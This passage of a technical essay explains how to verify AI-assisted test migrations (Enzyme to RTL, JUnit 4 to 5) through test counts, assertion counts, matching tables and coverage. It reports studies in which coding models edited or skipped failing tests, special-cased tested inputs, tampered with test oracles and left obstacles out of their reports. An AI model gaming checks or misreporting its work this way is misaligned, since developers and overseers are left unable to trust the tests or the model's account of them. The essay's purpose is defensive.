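This pattern matches "Cart 2" but not "Cart (2)", so the check for absence passes even if the page wrongly shows "Cart (2)". The same mistake in a check for presence would have made the test fail. But a broad pattern without this mistake makes a check for absence stricter, because more texts on the page would make it fail.

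Old tests have this weakness too. If someone renamed the class `cart-error` two years ago, the Enzyme line above has passed ever since, whether or not the error was on the page. A companion test can guard against this by causing the error and finding the message with exactly the same query, which shows that the query can find something. Without one, an empty check for absence looks normal in the run, because the assertion executes, the count matches, and the coverage is the same. The problem shows up only when the page contains the thing that shouldn't be there and the test still passes.

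### Expected values copied from the current output

The old test contains the right expected values, so a migration should rarely need new ones. But suppose the new setup leaves out `initialCount`, the number of items the cart starts with. In JavaScript, subtracting 1 from a missing number gives NaN ("not a number"), so the page shows "NaN items". A model may then copy "NaN items" from the error message into the test as the expected value.

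```jsx
render(<Cart onChange={onChange} />);               // initialCount is missing
await user.click(screen.getByRole('button', { name: 'Remove' }));
expect(screen.getByText('NaN items')).toBeInTheDocument();
```

This test passes, and it would still pass if `remove` subtracted 2, because the result would still be NaN. Few reviewers would miss "NaN", but a setup that starts from 5 instead of 3 would produce a plausible number, which is easier to overlook.

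A copied value can also turn an existing bug into a requirement. The cart shows "1 items" when one item is left. If the old test only checked that the text began with "1 item", it would pass with either the faulty or the correct wording. A new test that expects exactly "1 items" will fail when somebody corrects the grammar, and that developer will have to work out whether the test or the correction is wrong.

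Snapshot tests do this copying automatically. Jest's `toMatchSnapshot()` saves a component's output the first time it runs and compares later outputs with the saved one. A migrated snapshot test usually has no usable saved output, because Enzyme and RTL represent a component differently. Its first local run therefore accepts whatever the component produces.

Copied values show up clearly in the text of the tests as expected values that are in the new file but not in the old one. These differences can have innocent causes, such as a change of format, but each one is worth checking.

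### How often models get a pass the wrong way

Individual cases are easy to find. Zilberfeld (2026), in *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, describes a build in which a coding agent seven times declared a test wrong and rewrote it. One of the tests was supposed to reproduce a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which two operations finish, but it never made the operations race. The agent noticed this mistake itself, but Zilberfeld, who doesn't normally read the logs, learned about it only after asking Claude to search them. Some of the tests really were wrong, so a rewrite alone isn't evidence of a problem.

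Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured the behavior under controlled conditions. They took short, self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench and real bugs in large software projects from SWE-bench, then had a model change the tests to contradict the written description of the task. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value was wrong. In the "conflicting" version, the tests required two incompatible results for the same input. For the SWE-bench tasks, they also ran the altered tests against the known correct solution and discarded any that it passed.

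A model that follows the description can't pass these tests, so Zhong and colleagues counted every pass as cheating. The models could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to 10 times with feedback on the failures. The researchers told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 also wrote programs that treated the tested cases specially.

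The rates depended heavily on the conditions:

- On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest one. On SWE-bench, a stricter prompt only lowered it from 66% to 54%.
- Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. It also raised the average pass rate on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%.
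- Giving the models a way to stop and ask for a person lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

These percentages don't transfer directly to routine test migrations. The tasks in ImpossibleBench can't be passed legitimately, while most tests in a migration have a faithful translation that passes, so a model has less reason to look for another way to pass. The models tested are also more than a year old. But the rates in a migration could also be higher, because the benchmark's models were told not to edit the tests. A migration requires editing them, and no simple rule distinguishes a faithful translation from one that checks less.

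The closest parallel to ImpossibleBench is a test with no counterpart in the new framework, such as the one that read the cart's private `count`. If a program keeps returning the test to the model until it passes with the same assertions, the model is in roughly the same position as the models in that benchmark. The benchmark's results for the option to stop are probably the most relevant to this case, because the honest answer may be that a person needs to decide what to do with the test.

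Measured rates are lower on ordinary tasks. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team studied its own models during training. The tasks came from real changes to GitHub projects, and a set of tests decided whether the model had solved each one. An automated reviewer read the full record of each attempt. It found "test-oracle tampering", meaning interference with the checks that decide the result, in 3.69% of attempts, and tampering with the program that runs the evaluation in 8.25%. In 30% of attempts, the reviewer found that the model had fitted its solution too closely to the tests it could see.

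In that setting, attempts with test-oracle tampering solved 47.29% of their tasks, compared with 59.99% for all attempts. The Qwen Team had already closed off several known shortcuts, and models may tamper more often on tasks they are failing. A migration has less protection against tampering, because the work is accepted or rejected based on the edited test itself. The 3.69% figure comes from one model in training on bug fixes and similar changes, so it can't be used to estimate the rate in migrations, but it shows that tampering occurs on tasks not designed to be impossible.

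### What models leave out of their reports

A model that can't migrate a test properly may still do little harm if it says so. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behavior under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI reported that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

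Those two facts bear on how much a team can rely on a model to report its own difficulties, though neither shows that the models weaken tests. Slack's prompt, for instance, ended by telling the model to list any deviations from the instructions, or else to state that the output met all the conditions. A listed deviation shows a reviewer where to look, but a statement that there are none is much weaker evidence, particularly from a model that tends not to mention obstacles.

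### Measurements of agent-written tests

Two large studies of real projects come closer to the question of weakened assertions. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents in 2,807 GitHub repositories. Their program searched the added lines for assertions and sorted each change into one of eight categories. Five counted as weak:

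- no assertion
- only checks that something exists
- only true-or-false checks, with no comparison of values
- only checks that the code called a mock
- only snapshots

The three strong categories covered comparisons of values, checks of errors, contents or types, and combinations of these. Banik and colleagues put 80.2% of the changes in the weak categories. Two of the researchers labeled a sample of 384 changes by hand, and the program chose the same category in 86.7% of cases.

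The 80.2% overstates the problem, because the program analyzed only added lines. An agent that corrects one line of setup in a file full of good assertions would count as having written no assertion. Banik and colleagues acknowledge this and regard newly created files as the fairer comparison. In those, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data are from December 2024 to July 2025, so they describe much older agents. The study also doesn't compare the agents' tests with tests written by people, and an assertion it classifies as "strong" may still check the wrong value. Sorting assertions by their form also cannot distinguish Slack's `/2 items/i`, followed by `toBeInTheDocument()`, from the exact version, which has the same form.

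*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compares agents with people, and its results are more favorable to the agents. It covers 114,134 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that 391 Java projects accepted between January 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests with detectable help from an agent modified existing tests less often than the others (odds ratios of 0.70–0.76, where 1 would mean no difference) and also deleted them less often (0.51–0.77). They added tests more often, and the added tests were more likely to contain a check of the result. In this sample of ordinary work, agents don't appear to delete inconvenient tests more than people do. But these changes had already been accepted, and a test migration consists almost entirely of modifying existing tests, which the agents did less often here.

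Neither study compares old assertions with their replacements to see which accept more. Lee's small repair experiment, described earlier, found weakened tests, but they were newly written rather than migrated. Alves and colleagues studied migrated tests. They compared coverage to detect changes of intent, found none among the 233 versions that passed, and concluded that the migrations had preserved the tests' behavior. But coverage would also have stayed the same if a model had replaced an exact comparison with a loose one, so the rate of weakened assertions remains unknown. Many of the 233 were duplicates, and reading the distinct ones beside their originals would take a few days at most.

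## Setting up a migration so that its result can be checked

Comparing a migrated test with its original is much easier if the original still runs and the production code hasn't changed during the migration. A team has to arrange this before it rewrites the first test, because some of the evidence is hard to recover afterwards.

### Freezing the production code

The team should migrate the tests against one fixed version of the production code. If the model can edit that code as well as the tests, it can make a failing test pass by changing the code. Even a harmless edit makes the old and new test results harder to compare, because a difference could come from either the tests or the code.

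A freeze doesn't have to stop other work. HubSpot migrated more than 76,000 tests over two and a half years with almost no automation, and few companies could leave their product unchanged for that long. It is enough if each change proposed by the migration contains only tests. In a project whose test files have names like `Cart.test.jsx`, this command lists every other file that the migration has touched since the chosen version, here called `migration-base`:

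```sh
git diff --name-only migration-base...HEAD | grep -vE '\.test\.(js|jsx|ts|tsx)$'
```

The CI server can reject any change for which the list isn't empty. This also catches new files in a `__mocks__` folder, which Jest can use in place of an installed package even if the test doesn't mention them.

Some tests can't be migrated without a small edit to the production code, such as the identifying label that the Thoughtworks technologist had to add. These edits belong in a separate change before the migration. The team can then run the old suite on that change, and because the tests haven't changed, a pass is the usual evidence that the edit didn't break anything they cover.

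Even with the production code frozen, a model could pass by doing nothing. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents move whole projects to new technologies, points out that a project returned unchanged passes all its tests, and that adding more tests wouldn't help. It therefore checks separately that the migration happened. For Enzyme, a search for remaining imports is enough. Asana's definition of done, "no more Enzyme", is a check of this kind, but deleting every Enzyme test would also satisfy it.

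### Keeping the old tests runnable

Upgrading to React 18 stops the Enzyme tests from running. It is safer to migrate the tests on React 17, using a version of React Testing Library that supports it, and upgrade React in a later change. A team that upgrades first can't run an old test and its replacement on the same faulty component, and can't easily tell whether a new test fails because of the migration or because of React 18. Putting each new test in its own file beside the old one keeps both available until the team has compared them.

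The same problem can arise in Java. Projects that use the testing framework JUnit can run old JUnit 4 tests beside JUnit 5 tests using a component called the Vintage engine. The open-source tool OpenRewrite rewrites code according to fixed rules called recipes. Its standard recipe for moving from JUnit 4 to JUnit 5, *JUnit Jupiter migration from JUnit 4.x*, converts the tests but also removes JUnit 4 and the Vintage engine from the project's dependencies. A team that wants to run its old tests again has to leave those steps out or keep a copy of the project from before the migration. Leaving steps out is easy. For example, Apache Druid, a database project, used its own copy of the recipe with some rules disabled.

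### Recording the old suite's results

Before the migration, the team should run the old suite and save each test's result by name, including skips and failures. Totals can hide changes, because one old skip may disappear while a new one appears. If a test failed before the migration and its replacement passes on the same production code, either the old test was wrong or the new one checks something else. According to Covey-Brandt, Airbnb's program added a comment to each file with the number of tests that passed, failed and were skipped. Counting the same things in the old files first would give a baseline.

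A single run can miss flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. If a test fails 10% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 41% in five runs and 88% in twenty. In a retry loop, a random failure counts as a mistake, so a faithful test may go back to the model, which may then loosen a correct assertion. Asana's engineers had to intervene most often because of slow and flaky tools, including checks that gave different results locally and on the CI server. By then, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, Asana had already worked on mocks, test data and coverage measurement in an earlier phase of the migration.

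### Locking the test configuration

Configuration files determine which tests the runner looks for, how long it waits for them and what code it runs before each one. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) had models upgrade Java projects to newer versions of Java and describes two ways they got around failing tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash edited a project's build file to exclude the two tests that failed. GPT-4.1 instead added a condition to a test so that it would be skipped on newer versions of Java.

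Locking the configuration would have prevented the first but not the second, because a model migrating tests must be able to edit them. If the runner reports the second test as skipped, the team will find it by comparing the reported skips with the recorded ones. If the test returns early instead, the team will need to check how many assertions ran.

The migration needs some configuration changes, such as installing RTL. A person can make these first, check that the old suite still gives the recorded results, and then lock the files. Using file permissions or an automatic check is more reliable than telling the model to leave the files alone, since models in ImpossibleBench often edited tests they had been told not to modify.

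Asana's whole prompt was five sentences long. It gave a directory, a test command and an instruction to prefer files that were easy to convert. It set no retry limit and didn't forbid changes to the configuration or the production code. Asana also tried longer prompts and more elaborate setups, and almost all of them made the results worse. This is only a weak argument against locks, since they don't make the prompt any longer. OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026) adds that each agent worked in a separate copy of the codebase and that an engineer reviewed every proposed change. A reviewer could have noticed an altered configuration file, but an automatic check would have been more dependable.

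A team can also hide some of the material it will use to check the model's work. In *CodeMeepo* (2026), a system that migrates production code, the agents that write the code see a report of the acceptance test results but not the tests themselves. A model migrating tests has to read the old tests, but a team that plans to compare the old and new tests on faulty versions of the code can hide those versions from the model.

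### Logging attempts and setting a limit

Logging the number of attempts each file needed is useful because tests that pass on later attempts are more likely to have been weakened. The log should also contain the text of each attempt, so that a reviewer can compare the last failing version with the first passing one and see whether the model corrected a mistake, such as a wrong button name, or loosened an assertion.

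Covey-Brandt reports that most of Airbnb's simple and medium files were finished within 10 attempts, so 10 seems a reasonable starting limit. A low limit creates more work for people, though. Airbnb's first bulk run completed 75% of about 3,500 files and left nearly 900. Four days of improving the prompts and scripts reduced that to just under 100. Engineers then finished those in a week, starting from the model's failed versions. At that pace, finishing all 900 by hand would have taken about nine weeks, longer than the six weeks the entire migration took.

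However, a person who takes over doesn't have to rewrite every file. Airbnb's engineers picked 5 to 10 files with the same problem, changed the prompt or script, and tried again. This makes sense when the model lacks information, such as the right setup for a component. When a test reads private data that RTL can't reach, a better prompt won't help, and somebody has to decide what the new test should check. The count of attempts should carry over between reruns. Otherwise, a file that went through 10 attempts with each of five prompts will look as if it needed only 10.

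The limit on unattended retries can also depend on what the code does. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) recommends that a person divide an old codebase into zones before agents start work. Agents can work quickly in isolated, well-tested zones, but a person works with the agent on every step in areas such as billing and authentication. A test migration might allow no unattended retries for files in those sensitive areas.

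### What checking a rule establishes

OpenRewrite parses source code into a tree that records the type of each expression and the formatting, changes parts of the tree, and turns it back into text. Its *Recipe conventions and best practices* requires a recipe to give the same result for the same tree and settings. If a recipe can't determine that a change is safe, it should leave the code alone, and its author should test that it does.

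If a rule converts 10,000 assertions, engineers can read the rule and test it on each kind of assertion it is meant to handle, which gives them evidence about all 10,000. If a model converts them, engineers can read 50 conversions to estimate how often it makes mistakes, but that doesn't show whether any particular conversion they haven't read is right.

The many duplicates in the experiment by Alves and colleagues suggest that models can be quite consistent on the same input, but that doesn't show that a model will treat two different tests the same way. A prompt can also cause a systematic mistake. An example in one of their prompts led the models to add setup functions to tests that didn't need them. Once a reviewer notices such a pattern, they can search for the other cases, but that search won't find mistakes that the model made only once.

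A wrong rule is wrong everywhere it applies. JUnit 4 and JUnit 5 put the message of an assertion in different places:

```java
assertNotEquals("IDs must differ", oldId, newId);   // JUnit 4
assertNotEquals(oldId, newId, "IDs must differ");   // JUnit 5
```

A badly written rule might change only the import and leave the first line as it is. If the IDs are strings, the line still compiles, but JUnit 5 compares "IDs must differ" with `oldId` and treats `newId` as the message. These strings will almost always differ, so every such test would pass, with the same number of assertions and the same coverage. Once someone finds the mistake, correcting the rule and running it again fixes all the affected tests.

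Tests of a rule only help if they include the cases where it goes wrong. OpenRewrite describes a common mistake in which a recipe treats a repository with several projects as if it had only one. The recipe's unit tests won't catch this, because an author who hasn't thought of such repositories won't write a test for them.

### Uber's migration from JUnit 4 to JUnit 5

*How Uber Executed A JUnit Migration at Massive Scale* (Mishra and Vejju, 2026) describes the largest of these rule-based migrations. Uber's Java repository had more than 600,000 JUnit 4 tests in 15 million lines of code. The company converted over 75,000 test classes and changed 1.25 million lines within four months.

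Uber first built a test runner that could run JUnit 4 and JUnit 5 tests together. The engineers then counted how often the repository used each JUnit 4 feature, so they could write rules for the most common ones. They started from OpenRewrite's standard recipe and added rules for Uber's own test utilities. A filter excluded any file that used a feature not on the supported list, because a half-converted file would have broken the build.

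For each group of tests, a script applied the rules, updated the dependencies, built the code and ran the tests. Each group that passed became a proposed change. There were more than 5,000 of these, and the CI system checked each one with integration tests, a linter and a code coverage requirement. When the build failed, the engineers looked for common causes, added rules and ran the process again. When tests failed, they reverted the affected files to JUnit 4 because diagnosing each failure would have taken too long.

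Returning a failing file to its old framework avoids the main problem with retry loops, rewriting a test until some version of it passes. The old test still checks whatever it checked before, but the migration is left unfinished. Uber could accept this because both kinds of test could run together. A company moving to React 18 can't do the same, because it can't keep its Enzyme tests.

Uber's checks could still have missed a rule that weakened tests without lowering coverage, so the rules themselves need checking. For example, 751 files used a JUnit 4 feature called `ExpectedException`, which makes a test pass if the code raises a certain error. Documentation in the source repositories of Chromium, the browser project, warns that any statements after the one that raises the error never run:

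```java
thrown.expect(IllegalStateException.class);
cart.remove("apple");            // raises the error
assertEquals(0, cart.size());    // never runs
```

The JUnit 5 replacement, `assertThrows`, takes as an argument the code that should raise the error. The last assertion will run for the first time if a rule passes only the call to `remove`, but it still won't run if the rule passes both lines. Reading the rule and trying it on a few examples would show which happens in every file with this pattern.

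Mishra and Vejju write that Uber also tried and failed to migrate several test classes at once with generative AI, and that it used AI only to debug test and build failures. Gergely, by contrast, attributes the migration to "two engineers and AI" and uses it as an example of what AI tools have made practical. InfoQ's *Uber Migrates 75,000+ Test Classes from Junit 4 to Junit 5* correctly describes it as a rule-based migration. Uber's experience therefore isn't evidence that models can migrate tests reliably, and it isn't strong evidence that they can't, because Mishra and Vejju don't name the model or describe how the attempt failed.

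### Where rules run out

JUnit 4 and JUnit 5 are similar enough that rules can migrate most tests, though usually not all. In one open-source project, the pull request *GH-4544 Openrewrite migration to junit5* applied the standard recipe, then reverted the modules that no longer compiled and left JUnit 4 in a few places. Enzyme and RTL differ much more, and the rules Slack wrote converted no more than 45% of the code in its evaluation files.

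May and colleagues found a similar limit when upgrading Java itself. OpenRewrite successfully upgraded 7.0% of 228 projects to Java 17, compared with 52.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model they tested. OpenRewrite couldn't parse 69 of the projects. May and colleagues note that it is meant to save developers time, not to complete upgrades without them, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. The gap would presumably be wider with current models.

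### Combining rules and a model

A team can let rules convert the simple parts of a file and give the rest to a model. Slack's rules, for instance, left comments on the code they couldn't convert, and the model received the partly converted file. Evidence that the rules work correctly then applies only to the lines the model leaves unchanged. Slack prompted the model to return the entire file, so it could have altered lines that the rules had converted correctly. If the team saves the rules' output before the model starts, reviewers can compare it with the final file and concentrate on the lines the model changed.

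Rules can also disable tests that they can't convert. Moderne's *Migrate Spring Boot 2.x projects to JUnit 5 from JUnit 4* describes a recipe that lists the tests it has disabled because they use certain features of PowerMock, a mocking library. The suite can pass with these tests disabled, so the team should add them to its record of skipped tests and keep the migration open until someone has migrated them all.

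A model can also write a program that migrates the tests, instead of rewriting each test itself. People then have one program to read and test, and they can run it again after correcting a mistake. This won't help with tests that each need a different judgement, but it may be a good choice for a pattern that occurs hundreds of times.

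## Counting tests and matching old tests to new ones

After a passing run, the easiest further check is to compare the runner's totals with those the team recorded for the old suite. This takes minutes and reveals missing tests. Missing assertions are harder to find because most test runners don't report assertions.

### What the totals show

Suppose the old suite had 1,200 tests, of which the runner skipped 10.

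| New run | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| 1,150 found, 10 skipped | The runner no longer finds some tests, or the model deleted or merged them |
| 1,200 found, 60 skipped | A `test.skip` or `test.only` is still in a file, or the machine doesn't meet some test's conditions |
| 1,250 found, 10 skipped | The model split some tests, or the runner is collecting old files as well as new ones |
| 1,200 found, 10 skipped | Nothing has changed, or losses and additions cancel out |

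The comparison should include failures, since an old failure that has disappeared needs an explanation.

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automated release check that passed for about two weeks while much of it wasn't running. On the recorded run, one part had run neither of its two cases and another had run six of its eight. A database wasn't ready, so the affected cases produced no results, and the check looked for violations only in the results it had. Jeon changed the check to calculate the expected number of cases from the case definitions and fail if fewer had run. The next build failed because the second part had again run only six of its eight cases.

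In a migration, the expected number of tests has to come from the old suite, because a count taken from the new files would leave out any test the model dropped.

### Why equal totals prove little

A migration can keep every test's name and remove every assertion without changing the test counts. Suites with more tests tend to catch more faults, but only because the tests usually check something. Even a search for tests without assertions would miss most of the lost assertions. Alves and colleagues found a Pytest assertion in 85% of the versions migrated by Claude Sonnet 4 and 84% of those migrated by GPT-4o, but that measure would also count a version that kept only one of its five assertions.

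A correct migration can also change the number of tests. Two Enzyme tests might click the same Remove button, one to check the number on the page and the other to check the callback, and a single RTL test can do both. An Enzyme test that calls `setProps` three times may be clearer as three RTL tests.

Tests generated from a table of inputs cause further confusion. This code contains one written test, but Jest reports three:

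```jsx
test.each([
  [3, '2 items'],
  [6, '5 items'],
  [10, '9 items'],
])('Remove from a cart of %i', async (start, text) => { /* ... */ });
```

A parameterized test with a three-row table appears as one test in the source file, but the test runner counts it as three. If a model rewrites it as one test that loops over the rows, the runner's total falls by two although the same checks run. If the model keeps the table but leaves out a row, a search of the file still finds one test, and only the runner's total shows the loss.

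Searching code for tests can give a very different count from running them. Андрій-Ка's *Analysis of changes in the Bun codebase after the rewrite* found 18,610 tests by searching the text of Bun's files, and warned that the real number was probably several thousand higher. Sumner counted 60,624 tests run on Linux. The run covered 4,174 files and the search only 1,546, so generated tests can't explain the whole difference. HubSpot measured calls to Enzyme's render methods during test runs. It had decided early on that searching its code would be misleading, because programs generated many of its tests and shared setup code often made the Enzyme calls.

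### One row for each old test

A matching table is a stronger check. It has a row for each test in the old suite, which names the new test or tests that replace it or gives a reason for removing it. Below each test are its assertions with their counterparts. Here is part of one for the cart, assuming that it also has an `empty()` method:

| Old suite | Counterpart | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Test: Remove takes one item out | same name | |
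| – page shows "3 items" | `getByText('3 items')` | |
| – page shows "2 items" | `getByText(/2 items/i)` | looser |
| – `onChange` receives 2 | none | lost |
| Test: remove() lowers the count | Remove takes one item out | merged |
| – `state('count')` is 2 | "2 items" on the page | merged |
| Test: empty() clears the cart | none | removed, no button calls `empty()` |
| – `state('count')` is 0 | none | obsolete |

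A program can fill in most of the test rows by matching names if the migration keeps them, as Slack's prompt required. A model can suggest counterparts for the remaining tests and for the assertions. Its suggestions need checking, and a program can do part of this by confirming that each old test has a row and that each new test named in the table exists and has run. Jeon's repaired check could return pass, violation or "unable to determine", and the last counted as a failure. An empty row should also count as a failure.

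Matching old tests to new ones takes considerable work, but much less than the migration itself. Slack had more than 15,000 Enzyme tests and estimated that converting them would take over 10,000 hours of engineering time. If a person had to spend two minutes on one row in ten, checking the table would take about 50 hours.

### Counting the assertions that run

Some test runners already count assertions. PHPUnit, a framework for the programming language PHP, ends a successful run with a line such as ["OK (2 tests, 2 assertions)"], and according to PHPUnit's *Risky Tests* it flags any test that neither runs an assertion nor sets an expectation on a mock. Jest doesn't print the number, but a few lines in a setup file can save it for each test:

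```js
const fs = require('fs');

afterEach(() => {
  const { testPath, currentTestName, assertionCalls } = expect.getState();
  fs.appendFileSync('assertions.tsv',
    `${testPath}\t${currentTestName}\t${assertionCalls}\n`);
});
```

The same lines work for Enzyme and RTL tests, since Jest can run both. The team should also count the assertions written in each file, because the two counts catch different problems:

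| What went wrong | Tests run | Assertions written | Assertions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runner doesn't find or skips a test | falls | same | falls |
| The model deleted an assertion | same | falls | falls |
| The assertion is in a loop over an empty list, or after an early return | same | same | falls |
| A `waitFor` has no `await` | same | same | often the same |
| The assertion is looser, or its expected value is wrong | same | same | same |
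| A mock replaces the tested code | same | same | same |
| A check for absence looks for the wrong text | same | same | same |

A missing `await` often goes undetected because `waitFor` runs its first check immediately. That check counts as executed even if it fails and the test ends before the next check.

Counts of executed assertions are comparable only when they come from passing tests. According to PHPUnit's manual, a failed assertion ends its test, so the later ones don't run, and the same is true in Jest. The runs should also use the same platform. Bun's suite, for example, ran 5% fewer tests but 27% fewer assertions on Windows than on Linux. `waitFor` can also inflate the count for an RTL test, because Jest counts every repeated check.

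A test can also be set to fail if the wrong number of assertions run. In Jest, `expect.assertions(3)` makes a test fail unless exactly three assertions run, and `assert.expect()` does the same in QUnit, another JavaScript framework. The npm plugin `babel-jest-assertions` adds such a line to every test, using the number of assertions written in it. This catches assertions that the test never reaches, but not deleted ones, because the plugin counts the assertions in the new file.

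### How much a lower count matters

The best evidence that a falling assertion count matters is Zhang and Mesbah's *Assertions Are Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2015). They took the test suites of five Java projects, kept every test, and removed assertions at random. They then ran each reduced suite against mutants, copies of the production code with one small deliberate fault each. Suites with more assertions failed on more mutants, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.98.

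Zhang and Mesbah's experiment resembles a migration that keeps the tests but loses their assertions, with two differences. They counted the assertions written in the tests, not the ones executed. They also removed assertions at random, whereas a model trying to make the tests pass would tend to drop the ones that were hard to satisfy. Tests without assertions would still detect some faults, because between 27% and 72% of the detected mutants, depending on the project, made the program crash.

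A newer study, *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026), appears to contradict them. Models wrote suites for 100 Python classes, and suites with more assertions caught slightly fewer mutants (r = −0.27). But this correlation compares suites for different classes by different models, and the classes that need many assertions may be harder to test. The study's paired results are more useful here. On the 52 classes where both versions ran, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 73 assertions without extended thinking and 40 with it, and the share of mutants caught fell only from 94.3% to 93.2%.

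A suite can lose almost half its assertions and still catch nearly as many faults if the lost ones were redundant. *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (2024) traced detected mutants to individual assertions and found that many assertions caught none, while others in the same test caught many. A lower assertion count is therefore a reason to check which assertions are missing, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of the harm.

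### A file with 12 missing assertions

In a hypothetical example, a file has 12 tests for the cart, which execute 31 assertions. The model returns 12 new tests with the same names. All of them pass, but they execute only 19 assertions.

In this file, each of the 19 corresponds to one old assertion, so 12 old ones have no counterpart that runs. This isn't always the same as the difference between the totals. If the model had added two new assertions, 14 old ones would be missing. The reviewer puts each missing assertion into one of three classes:

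- Merged: something else in the new tests fails on the same faults.
- Obsolete: the team no longer wants the tests to catch what it caught.
- Lost: the team still wants it, and nothing replaces it.

| Missing assertions | Number | What the new file has | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Remove button exists, checked before a click | 4 | `getByRole`, which raises an error if the button is missing | merged |
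| The private data has a field called `count` | 3 | nothing | obsolete |
| `onChange` receives the right number | 2 | nothing | lost |
| Each of three product rows says "In stock" | 3 | the same assertion, in a loop over an empty list | lost |

The four merged assertions are typical of a move to RTL, whose queries often serve as assertions without adding to the assertion count. To check this, a reviewer can delete the button from a copy of the component and see whether all four tests fail. The three obsolete ones would fail if someone renamed the field, a change users would never notice.

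The last row shows why both counts are needed. The old file had 29 written assertions, one of which ran three times in a loop. The new file has 20, including the one that never runs. Comparing only written assertions would show nine missing and leave out the "In stock" checks.

Once someone restores the five lost assertions, the file should execute 24 assertions. Every assertion left out of that count has an explanation, but the count doesn't show that the 24 are as strict as the old ones. It would still be 24 if one of them now accepted any call to `onChange`, so the reviewer has to compare the text of each old assertion with its new version.

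### The objection that matching preserves bad tests

Many engineers would object to this procedure. A team that shares HubSpot's or Dodds's view leaves Enzyme to stop testing the internals of components, and matching every old test to a new one seems to carry the old suite's mistakes into the new framework. Models already tend to stay close to the old code. Those that Alves and colleagues tested mostly translated line by line, and rarely used Pytest's more advanced features unless the prompt mentioned them.

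This is a good argument against porting every test, but a matching table doesn't require that. A team can remove half its tests if it writes down which ones and why. Writing a separate reason for each of tens of thousands of tests would waste time, so one reason will often have to cover a whole group.

Some reasons for removing a whole group of tests are too broad, though. "Reads private data" is true of the test that calls `remove()` and checks `state('count')`, but that test also catches a cart that wrongly subtracts 2 from the count. To justify removing it, the team would need to name a new test that catches the same fault or explain why the fault wouldn't affect users. If it can do neither, removing the test may still be right, but the team should know that this leaves a gap in coverage.

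Jarred Sumner gave a small example of such a list for Bun's port, after someone on Hacker News suggested that the port had passed because its tests had changed. He said the merge had changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141, and that no existing test had lost an assertion. Tests of deeply nested input now used 200,000 levels instead of 25,000, because the Rust version needed less memory per level and no longer hit the limit at the old depth. Another reader replied that the test changes would have been easier to review in a separate pull request.

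A reviewer can read 141 removed lines. But a test migration rewrites almost every line of every test file, so the list of changed lines doesn't show which new test replaces which old one, and someone has to build the table that matches them.

### When the prompt asks for equal counts

Slack's instruction to keep the number of tests the same probably prevented some dropped tests, but it also made an equal count weaker evidence.

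As an invented example, suppose that without the instruction, 95% of faithful migrations and 60% of those that weaken a test keep the number of tests equal. An equal count then multiplies the odds that a file is faithful by 95/60, or about 1.6. With the instruction, the two shares might rise to 99% and 97%, since a model that can't convert a test can comply by leaving one with the right name and an empty body. The factor is then 1.02, so an equal count is almost worthless as evidence.

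None of the 17 rules in Slack's prompt covered the number of assertions, so comparing that number before and after the migration would still have been informative. A team can give the model one count as an instruction and keep the other for checking. But if a retry loop rejects files with too few assertions, the model can get past it by adding `expect(true).toBe(true)`. Sending back the missing assertion itself, for example that `onChange` must receive 2, and then reading the line the model adds is better.

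## Comparing code coverage before and after

Code coverage shows which production code the tests run, which counts of tests and assertions don't. Coverage tools are free and widely available, so many teams compare coverage before and after a migration. Airbnb has reported that its coverage was maintained. The comparison can reveal some losses, but it can miss a weakened test, which often runs the same code as the original.

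### What a coverage tool records

A coverage tool adds a counter to each statement of the production code before the tests run. For the cart's `remove` method, the result looks roughly like this:

```jsx
remove = () => {
  hits[0]++; const count = this.state.count - 1;
  hits[1]++; this.setState({ count });
  hits[2]++; this.props.onChange(count);
};
```

Statement coverage is the share of these counters that are above zero after the run. Line coverage is nearly the same, and differs only where a line contains several statements or a statement takes up several lines. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes that occurred at the points where the code can go two or more ways. Suppose the cart's callback were optional:

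```jsx
if (this.props.onChange) this.props.onChange(count);
```

A test that supplies a callback runs this whole line, so line coverage is 100%. But the condition is never false, so only one of the two branches runs, and branch coverage is 50%. Neither measure records whether a test compared a result with an expected value.

### Coverage of the cart

The cart component has six statements: two that set up `state` and `remove`, three inside `remove`, and one that returns the page. The table shows how many of these statements each test runs and how many of the five faulty carts from the earlier comparison make the test fail.

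| Test | Statements run | Faulty carts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Old Enzyme test | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Faithful RTL test | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| RTL test that only looks for the cart | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| The same test without its assertion | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| RTL test that looks for a "Remove item" button and returns early | 3 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
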